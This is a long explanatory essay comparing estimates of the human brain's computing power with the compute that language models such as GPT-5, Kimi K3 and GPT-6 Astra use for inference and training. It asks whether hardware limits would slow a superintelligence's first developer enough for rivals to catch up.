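# The computing power of the human brain and of large language models, and whether hardware would delay superintelligence

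## The argument and the quantities it compares

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the human brain with computers by processing power, or compute. They compare how much arithmetic a computer performs with how much it would need to perform to do what a brain does. They first used the comparison to forecast when artificial intelligence would equal people, and it now also bears on what might happen afterwards. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On one view, a company or state that built it would lack the hardware to exploit it at once, which would give rivals time to catch up.

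Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Matching the human brain takes a certain amount of compute.
2. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall short of that amount.
3. Superintelligence would therefore need more hardware than its first developer has.
4. Hardware grows slowly.
5. Rivals close the gap meanwhile.

No author seems to have made the whole argument. The list is a reconstruction from steps that different people hold, several of which they use to support quite different conclusions.

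### Who holds which step

Step 1 has the longest history. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a higher estimate in 2005. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence. Step 2 has no obvious advocate, but a reader might infer it by comparing a high estimate for the brain with the handful of chips that answer a query.

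*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a blog post about a talk Sandberg gave with Carl Shulman, comes closest to steps 3 and 4. If the software for human-level AI is fairly easy to find, Sandberg argues, somebody will build the first such AI as soon as a large project can barely afford the machine to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and progress from there can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard to find, hardware will have improved in the meantime, and the finished AI can run in many copies, or at great speed, from the first day. He calls this a "hardware overhang". He therefore accepts step 3 only in the first case, and concludes from it that an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up its own improvement) would start more slowly. His post has no step about rivals catching up, though he expects strong first-mover advantages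 in the overhang case.

Others hold a looser version of step 4. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, doubts that AI will improve itself rapidly while compute is often the limiting resource. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found two guests who argued that advanced AI needs specialised infrastructure that takes years to build, and who concluded that society would therefore have time to observe and respond, which is a different reassurance from the one in step 5.

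Step 5 has defenders, but few of them argue from hardware. One premise that Koçak and colleagues extracted from Yann LeCun's interview is that AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a lasting lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) is closer to the five-step argument because it allows that a leader may hit a bottleneck and slow down while others catch up, but that bottleneck need not be chips. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) links hardware to rivals most directly, saying that once a single superintelligence becomes affordable, more laboratories can afford one as the cost falls. All of these views conflict with the doctrine, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that even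 a small lead would grow into a "decisive strategic advantage", a position from which its holder could dominate every rival.

So hardly anyone argues directly for the move from step 4 to step 5. That move requires scarce chips to hold back the leader more than they hold back the pursuers, who also need chips.

### The units

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP counts the operations done, while FLOP/s (floating point operations per second) is the rate of doing them. Writers easily confuse the two because the plural "FLOPs" looks like the rate. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common reference point, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At that rate, it would do about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

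A language model consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model over a vast amount of text and gradually changes the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model processes and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. An H100 running at its full rated speed would classify the picture in ten microseconds and finish the training in a little under three hours.

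The brain's signalling cells are neurons. They send brief electrical pulses called spikes and pass signals to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Moravec uses round numbers of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

The estimates do not assume that neurons do floating point arithmetic. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. This is a weaker claim than step 1, which requires that no smaller amount would be enough. Carlsmith notes that a minimum is generally harder to establish than a sufficient amount. The argument needs the minimum because there would be no shortage if an AI could do the same work with less compute.

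There is another gap in the argument between steps 1 and 3. An estimate of the brain's computing power is at best a guide to the hardware needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence would be more capable than that, and there is no superintelligent brain from which to estimate its requirements. It might need much more hardware than a human-level system, or it might be a human-level system with better software, or many human-level systems working together.

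### Forecasting AI from hardware

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the mainframe he used in the early 1970s was far too slow even for simple stereo vision, so it had to be much further from matching a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs ("2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as the joke went).

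Moravec's 1998 estimate starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. He expected machines of that power to become cheap in the 2020s, and he took $1,000 as the price at which a humanlike "brain" would make economic sense. By his own account, his estimate was 10^12 in the 1970s. It rose to 10^13 when he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, and to 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead.

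Kurzweil made the same kind of argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that simulating what the brain's regions do would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19. Using the lower figure, he calculated that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he also forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, by 2029, and that a "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, would come around 2045.

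According to Carlsmith, a V100 chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000 in 2020. That matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, at ten times the price he forecast for the 2020s. The comparison is rough because an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same thing, but the result is respectable for a forecast made in the 1990s, especially since the decade had only just begun. Kurzweil's forecast was much further off. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what he expected it to buy in 2023.

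The more serious objection was always that people could have fast hardware without knowing what to run on it. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with computer speed were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power, and had gone into fields that seemed limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. He questioned whether progress in those other fields would follow the speed of machines. He also asked whether Moravec would endorse firing nearly all the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

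Moravec modeled the suggestion in a toy scenario where 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20. If ten researchers shared the whole budget, their machines would be fast enough by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could complete the necessary trial and error by then. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought that computer power was, under the circumstances, "the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil also accepted that hardware alone was not enough, and AI Impacts quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient".

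Machine learning has changed this objection. Training produces a language model's abilities from data and compute, so engineers don't write them by hand. As Carlsmith points out, a forecaster therefore has to count the hardware needed to train a system as well as the hardware needed to run it. Part of what Hanson called a knowledge problem has become a second hardware problem, with its own, usually much larger, compute estimate.

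### Four different gaps

"The gap" between brains and language models can therefore mean a difference in any of at least four quantities, and brains may be ahead on some but behind on others.

One quantity is compute per second while running. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a single H100 equals a brain on paper. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s for detailed simulation, matching a brain would take 10,000 H100s. Whether a brain or a model has more compute per second depends on which estimate of the brain one accepts and how many chips the model runs on.

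Comparing the total compute used in learning can give a quite different result from comparing compute per second. Thirty years are about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that works at 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. A developer who trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days at a third of their rated speed uses nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times the brain's total. The finished model might then run on only ten chips and use about as much compute per second as the brain. The totals differ because the model was trained on far more hardware than it needs to run, while a brain has only itself to learn on. If the brain worked at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, its total would be 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the model's.

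Storage is a separate quantity from processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 × 10^12 bytes, a fiftieth of that. But the figure for the brain is uncertain. In an example that Carlsmith reports, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes (10^16 bytes) to store the synapses of his brain simulation, a hundred times Moravec's allowance. He lacked the memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step. FLOP/s does not measure such memory limits, although even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data.

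Unlike a person's learning, a trained model can be copied onto any suitable machine. Moravec predicted in 1998 that big computers at the factory would do the training and the results would go into myriads of robots with modest processors. A developer's hardware headroom is the compute it has divided by the compute that one running system needs. The imaginary developer above, with 10,000 chips and a model that needs ten to run, could run 1,000 copies as soon as training ended. devrandom (2024), in the LessWrong forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, goes much further and expects that hardware able to train an AGI by present methods could run millions of copies at once. This is a projection, but the reasoning behind it is hard to avoid wherever training takes far more compute than running. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website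 If Anyone Builds It, uses the same reasoning to argue against the idea that the smartest AIs would tie up nearly all the world's computers.

If training the first human-level AI costs more than running it, a project that can afford to train it already owns the machines to run many copies. Sandberg's easy-software case instead supposed that this AI would arrive when a project could barely afford to run it. Step 3 can still hold, but only if a single superintelligent system takes up most of the hardware that trained it, or if even thousands of copies are too few for what the developer wants to do.

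## The compute a language model uses when it runs

A language model writes one token at a time, and its size largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. The model represents text as lists of numbers, and it computes each new list by multiplying numbers in the previous one by its parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, so a model that uses N parameters for a token needs about 2N FLOP to produce it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses this rule as the basis for a theory of how fast and how cheaply models can run.

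GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it needs about 350 billion FLOP per token. Many of the largest models since then use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. The N in the rule is the number of these active parameters, so Mixtral needs about 26 billion FLOP per token, though the machine still has to keep all 47 billion parameters in memory.

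### What the rule leaves out

Attention is the step in which a model compares the token at hand with the earlier tokens in its context, the text it can draw on. Both sides of the comparison come from the text, so no parameter enters into it and the rule of 2 FLOP doesn't count it. Each layer of the model makes several such comparisons in parallel, and each of these is the work of one "head". Erdil gives the extra cost per token as

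4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens of context.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, 61 layers and 64 attention heads. At two FLOP per active parameter, the model uses 66 billion FLOP per token, not counting attention. If it used ordinary attention with 128 numbers per head (an assumption, though a common size), attention would add about 2 million FLOP for every token of context. With 1,000 tokens of context, that would be 2 billion FLOP, or 3% more. With 128,000 tokens, the longest context the developers trained it on directly, it would be about 256 billion FLOP, nearly four times the 66 billion used for the parameters.

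Some developers have changed the design to limit this growth. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, and according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) 69 of them use "linear" attention. Those layers store a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so the compute they use per token stays the same however long the text gets. Only the other 24 compare each token with the whole context. The rule is therefore a good approximation for short texts but underestimates the compute for long ones, by an amount that depends on the design.

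### GPT-5 beside a brain

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the model has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it would use 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

Comparing a model's compute per token with a brain's FLOP/s requires a speed in tokens per second. Epoch AI takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought and converts it to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 tokens a second. At that speed, a copy of GPT-5 would use 0.8 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is between 1/1,200 and 1/200 of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

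The other way to compare a model with the brain is by the compute each uses on the same task. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on software tasks and tests AI systems on the same tasks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That is between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP, while a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in the hour. By this measure, the brain uses only 6 to 360 times as much compute as the model.

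The table repeats both comparisons for 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the two ends of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. All the ratios are calculated from the estimates above, and neither Carlsmith nor Epoch AI measured them.

| Brain estimate | GPT-5 at human thinking speed (0.8–5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) | GPT-5 at its rate on METR's tasks (2.8 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain 2 to 12 times higher | From brain 3.6 times higher to model 17 times higher |
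| 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain 200 to 1,200 times higher | Brain 6 to 360 times higher |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Brain 20,000 to 120,000 times higher | Brain 600 to 36,000 times higher |

So step 2 of the argument, that language models use less compute than the brain, holds for the middle estimate and holds by a wide margin for the high one. For the low estimate, whether it holds depends on the task, and a model that uses a million tokens might well do more arithmetic than the person it replaces.

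The right-hand column is probably the better comparison, because the middle column assumes that a token from GPT-5 is equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts that this holds generally: GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than one would expect from a person's thinking time, and far more on METR's tasks. But the right-hand column covers only software tasks, and its lower end is uncertain because a job that uses a million tokens is likely to involve long contexts, where attention adds to the arithmetic per token. If it tripled the total, the smallest shortfall at 10^15 would drop from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.

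### Parameters and synapses

Developers who release their models' weights (the parameters themselves) also reveal their size, so N does not have to be guessed. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral, 2026). Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. By the rule, the two models need about 104 and 208 billion FLOP per token respectively, both towards the lower end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. At human thinking speed, they would use roughly 1/1,200 and 1/600 of 10^15 FLOP/s.

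Outsiders' estimates of these numbers can be far from the true values. Before Moonshot AI released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure. An error that large suggests that Epoch AI's sixfold range for GPT-5 is about the right width.

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which is 100 to 1,000 times the number of parameters in Mistral Large 4 and 36 to 360 times the number in Kimi K3. Synapses and parameters are too different for these to be ratios of knowledge or capacity.

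A synapse records which neurons it connects as well as the strength of the connection. Identifying one neuron among the roughly 20 billion in the cortex takes about 34 bits. If the strength takes another 16, a synapse holds 50 bits, about three times as many as a 16-bit parameter. The brain's 10^14 synapses are about 100 times as numerous as Mistral Large 4's parameters, so by this count they hold about 300 times as much information.

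On the other hand, the brain has to build the same circuit many times. Each of the million points in Moravec's retina example needs its own wiring, whereas a computer program stores one edge detector and applies it at every point. Language models similarly apply the same parameters to every token. A synapse count therefore includes many near-duplicates that a computer would store once, as well as the connections that control the body. Nobody knows how many synapses would be left without these two groups.

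Synapses change in strength as a person learns, and also for fractions of a second after they have been active, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Information that a model picks up during a conversation is held in its context, and storing that context takes memory that the parameter count doesn't include.

At 8.3 tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 uses less compute than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, because it has far fewer connections at work. It uses 52 billion parameters for any one token, while the estimate is based on at least 100 trillion synapses. Each active parameter does at least as much arithmetic as the estimate allows for a synapse. A parameter does about 17 FLOP per second, and spreading 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives each synapse between 1 and 10.

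### Why one copy is slow and many are cheap

A chip has to fetch parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and for a single user the fetching takes far longer than the calculating. Erdil writes the time to produce a token on one chip, for a model that uses all its parameters, as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time: p × N / B
- arithmetic time: 2 × N × b / C

p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the chip's memory bandwidth (the number of bytes it can read per second), C is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, and b is the batch size (the number of conversations it serves at once).

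Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. An H100 reads about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it needs nearly 5 milliseconds to read all 16 billion bytes for each token. If it is serving one conversation, the arithmetic for a token takes 16 microseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for the other 99.7% of the time.

The remedy is to serve many users together. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for every conversation in the batch, so a second user adds almost no time. In this example, the time spent on arithmetic equals the time spent fetching parameters at a batch of about 300. Up to that size, the chip can give each user about 200 tokens a second, the same as it would give one user alone. Beyond it, everyone's tokens arrive more slowly and the cost per token stops falling.

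Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. Different conversations use different experts, so the hardware must read nearly all the parameters for a big batch, even though each token uses few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. If the choice of experts were random, a batch of 56 would use about 63% of them, and a batch of 300 more than 99%. Mistral Large 4 has 20 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so by Erdil's reasoning its break-even batch would be about 20 times as large as that of a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

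Memory also explains why a model that does so little arithmetic per token needs such large machines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a quantised version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Each chip is faster than an H100, so their combined rated speed is above 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than four times the middle estimate for a human brain. One conversation at human thinking speed needs less than a four-thousandth of that, and the chips can use some of the rest for other conversations.

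Long contexts reduce the number of tokens a chip can produce per second. For every new token, the chip has to read back the conversation's stored intermediate results, called the "KV cache". Conversations can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own cache. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth is therefore the usual bottleneck when a model generates text with a long context. Partly for such reasons, it assumes that chips serving models do useful arithmetic at only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Even so, each copy of GPT-5 running at human thinking speed would use at most about a tenth of an H100's capacity.

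Dividing one model among several chips makes a single copy faster, since each chip has less to read, but the chips must exchange partial results about four times per layer. These exchanges take longer with more chips, so beyond some number, which depends on the model, adding chips slows it down. Erdil calculates the best possible speeds on H100s, for short texts and under generous assumptions, as 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B on 11 chips, 234 for Llama 3 70B on 26, and 56 for GPT-4 (using a design that others had reported) on 173. Llama 3 8B runs a little under five times as fast on 11 chips as on one. Erdil concludes that at large scale, the delay in communication between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does.

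The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues against inferring an AI's speed of thought from its chip's clock. The clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons signal roughly 1 to 100 times a second, so some people conclude that an AI must think millions of times faster than a person. But a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's computation, needs at least 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently, which is about 100,000 ticks. A typical large model does around 200 of them in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds. Because the model can't start on a token until it has the previous one, it produces 50 tokens a second.

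One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, objected that this is a limit of shared hardware. The commenter argued that a machine with a separate multiplier for every parameter could run a model a million or more times faster than a brain, though for GPT-3.5 it would need about 300,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The post's author answered that signals would take too long to cross such a large chip, and the commenter proposed using thousands of small chips with optical links. They didn't settle the question, but the commenter agreed that slower, shared machines get more economic value out of the same silicon, which is presumably why companies buy them.

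Actual speeds are still close to those the post describes. Kimi K3 delivered 62 tokens a second at launch, about seven times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's measure. That doesn't mean it would finish a job seven times as fast. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 on METR's tasks, it would take between 27 minutes and four and a half hours to do work that takes a human an hour. With more chips, a developer could run such a model on thousands of tasks at once, but could do much less to speed up any one task.

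### What the shortfall might mean

If the middle brain estimate is about right, models may run on so much less compute because they lack capacity they will eventually need. In that case, an AI able to do everything a person can do would also need something like 10^15 FLOP/s. Alternatively, the brain may be a poor guide to the minimum, because evolution had to work with slow, noisy cells and a computer can reach the same results with less arithmetic.

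The second reading is nearly proved for tasks that models already complete. GPT-5 finishes some of METR's tasks with at most a sixth of the arithmetic that the brain would use according to the middle estimate, so the brain's amount can't be the minimum for those tasks. It is unclear how far this result extends to other tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and uses almost no compute, but that isn't evidence about the hardware needed to run a company.

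Newer models provide evidence on harder tasks. Mistral Large 4 is a useful case because its running compute is public. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming work done through a computer's command line, it completed 41% of the tasks in October 2026, up from 28% for a preview three weeks earlier. Stanciuc reports that the gain came from three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, so it didn't require a larger model. Kimi K3, with twice the active parameters, scored 21% on the same test. The figures come from a chart that Mistral published, and Kimi K3 was three months older, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, the results don't fit the idea that arithmetic per token is what limits these models on such work.

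Developers of the best closed models keep secret how much compute the models use when they run. Sometimes a total parameter count becomes public. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported Elon Musk's statement that xAI had built Grok 4.5 on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, but it didn't give the number of active parameters, which is needed to estimate the FLOP per token. Open models provide indirect evidence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind closed ones on average. If that is right, open models, which use a few hundred billion FLOP per token or less, can do most of what the leading closed models could do four months earlier.

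Mistral Large 4 failed more than half of Terminal-Bench, and Epoch AI points out that people can do many things that current AIs can't, no matter how much compute the AIs use when they run. Current AIs might need more parameters, since a larger model might succeed where a smaller one fails even after writing more tokens. Or they might need better training, in which case more hardware per copy wouldn't help much. The results so far favour the training explanation for programming and leave the question open for the rest of what people do.

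If the first reading is right anyway, human-level AI needs as many active parameters as the brain has synapses, or 10^14 at the lower count. At 2 bytes each, the parameters would fill 2 × 10^14 bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so one copy would need 2,500 H100s. Running at human thinking speed, it would use about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The 2,500 chips are rated at 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total, and at 5% to 30% of that speed they could run between 75 and 450 copies, as long as the contexts took up little memory. Most of the hardware cost would therefore come from running the first copy, and the developer could run the next 74 at almost no extra hardware cost.

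## The compute used to train a language model and to raise a human

On most estimates, a brain uses more compute per second than a language model does. For learning, the order reverses.

To learn from a token, a computer first runs the model on it, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, reaches that total at about age ten.

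Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times what the same brain does in thirty years. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain's computing power.

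| Brain estimate | Brain's total by age 30 | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | Grok 4 50,000 times higher |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | Grok 4 500 times higher |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 5 times higher |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP | Brain 2,000 times higher |

The two totals are equal if the brain performs 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's plausible range. The last row requires each synapse to do the equivalent of one to ten million FLOP every second, and Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Even on the 10^17 estimate, Grok 4 is not the only model whose training compute exceeds the human total. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 (Grok-3, also from xAI) and projects around 30 of them by the start of 2027.

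More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any other model at the time but wasn't markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

The totals also cover only the final training run. By that measure, GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI points out, but OpenAI probably used more to develop GPT-5, counting experiments. The company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

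### The largest run of 2026

Grok 4 is more than a year old, and larger training runs have almost certainly followed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It described the model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI seems to have published a FLOP figure for the run.

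The number and type of chips give a rough estimate of Astra's training compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, which perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at a third of their rated speed, they performed about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. At 8-bit precision, which doubles the rated speed, the total would be 1.4 × 10^27. The length of the run and the share of rated speed are assumptions, so the true total could easily be a few times higher or lower. By this estimate, training Astra took 700 to 1,400 times as much computation as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in thirty years.

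Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, so Astra may have fallen somewhat short of the trend, or OpenAI may have trained it for longer than 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The length of runs is limited because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish first. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips.

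### Ten trillion tokens and a childhood

A language model also learns from far more text than any person encounters. Mordecki (2026) estimates in *Hostages* that a model trains on about 10^13 words or tokens, while a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, so the model gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Mordecki is a mathematician writing about his profession and cites no source for these numbers, but they pass a rough check. Over twenty years, 10^8 words is about 14,000 a day, or an hour and a half of speech. 10^9 words is 137,000 a day, which would take six hours of fast reading, so most people are probably nearer 10^8.

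The newest models are trained on at least 10^13 tokens. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, OpenAI ticked the form's highest band, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the training data, and estimates of the compute for the final training run leave out the compute used to write it.

The brain does much more computing per word than GPT-3 did in training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, or between 6 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^15 for every word a person hears or reads. GPT-3's training took about 10^12 FLOP per token. Much of the brain's work is unrelated to language, but the difference suggests that people may partly make up for having little text by doing more computing on each word.

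A common reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, assuming the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes per token, has received 2 × 10^13 bytes, about a fiftieth as much.

Counting raw bytes exaggerates the child's advantage, however, because what the eye sees in one second is nearly the same as what it saw in the last. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so neither requires the extra data from vision. Models now learn from pictures and sound too. OpenAI reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video for Astra, while a thirty-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours. This comparison overstates the model's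 advantage, because Astra received part of the audio and video as transcripts, captions or other text. A child can also pick things up and see what happens, which isn't possible with a recording.

Another reply is that evolution did most of the training before the child was born, but the size of the genome limits how far this can be true. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. At two bytes each, the parameters of Mistral Large 4 take up about 2,800 times as much space. The genome therefore can't pass on anything like the knowledge in a language model, and it has to describe the rest of the body too. It can pass on a plan for a brain that learns well, including its layout, its learning rules and drives such as curiosity. These are closer to what a developer learns from experiments than to the parameters a training run produces. If a comparison counts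 evolution as part of the brain's training, it should therefore also count decades of AI research as part of the model's.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI and when somebody could afford it. By "transformative" she meant AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her biological comparisons, which she called anchors, included the computation done in a human lifetime and over the course of evolution.

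The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs by age 30. Cotra then adjusted this figure upwards because human-designed machines often perform worse than their natural counterparts.

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at a given time, most of them very small, together performed about 10^25 FLOP/s on average. Over roughly a billion years, or somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, that makes about 10^41 FLOP.

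Cotra gave a combined weight of 75% to four anchors that lie between the lifetime and evolution anchors. For three of them, she assumed a neural network of roughly the brain's scale and estimated how much training it would need. These three differed in how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. For the fourth, she based the number of parameters on the size of the genome. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

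After allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, she estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the 50% date up to 2040, partly because she had come to think AI that could automate AI research would be enough.

The lifetime and evolution anchors both look worse now than they did in 2020. The largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP around 2022, and the resulting models were not transformative, so a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the methods of the time. This counts less against Cotra's adjusted version, which allowed for machines that learn less efficiently than brains. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it wouldn't reach the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP until about 2046, yet models trained with a tiny fraction of that already do hours of skilled programming.

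Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI. He has an interest in making that claim, and AGI in his sense might not transform the economy, as Cotra's definition requires. If he is nearly right, the training compute needed for AGI was somewhere around 10^27 FLOP. That is about a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime at the middle brain estimate, and a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor.

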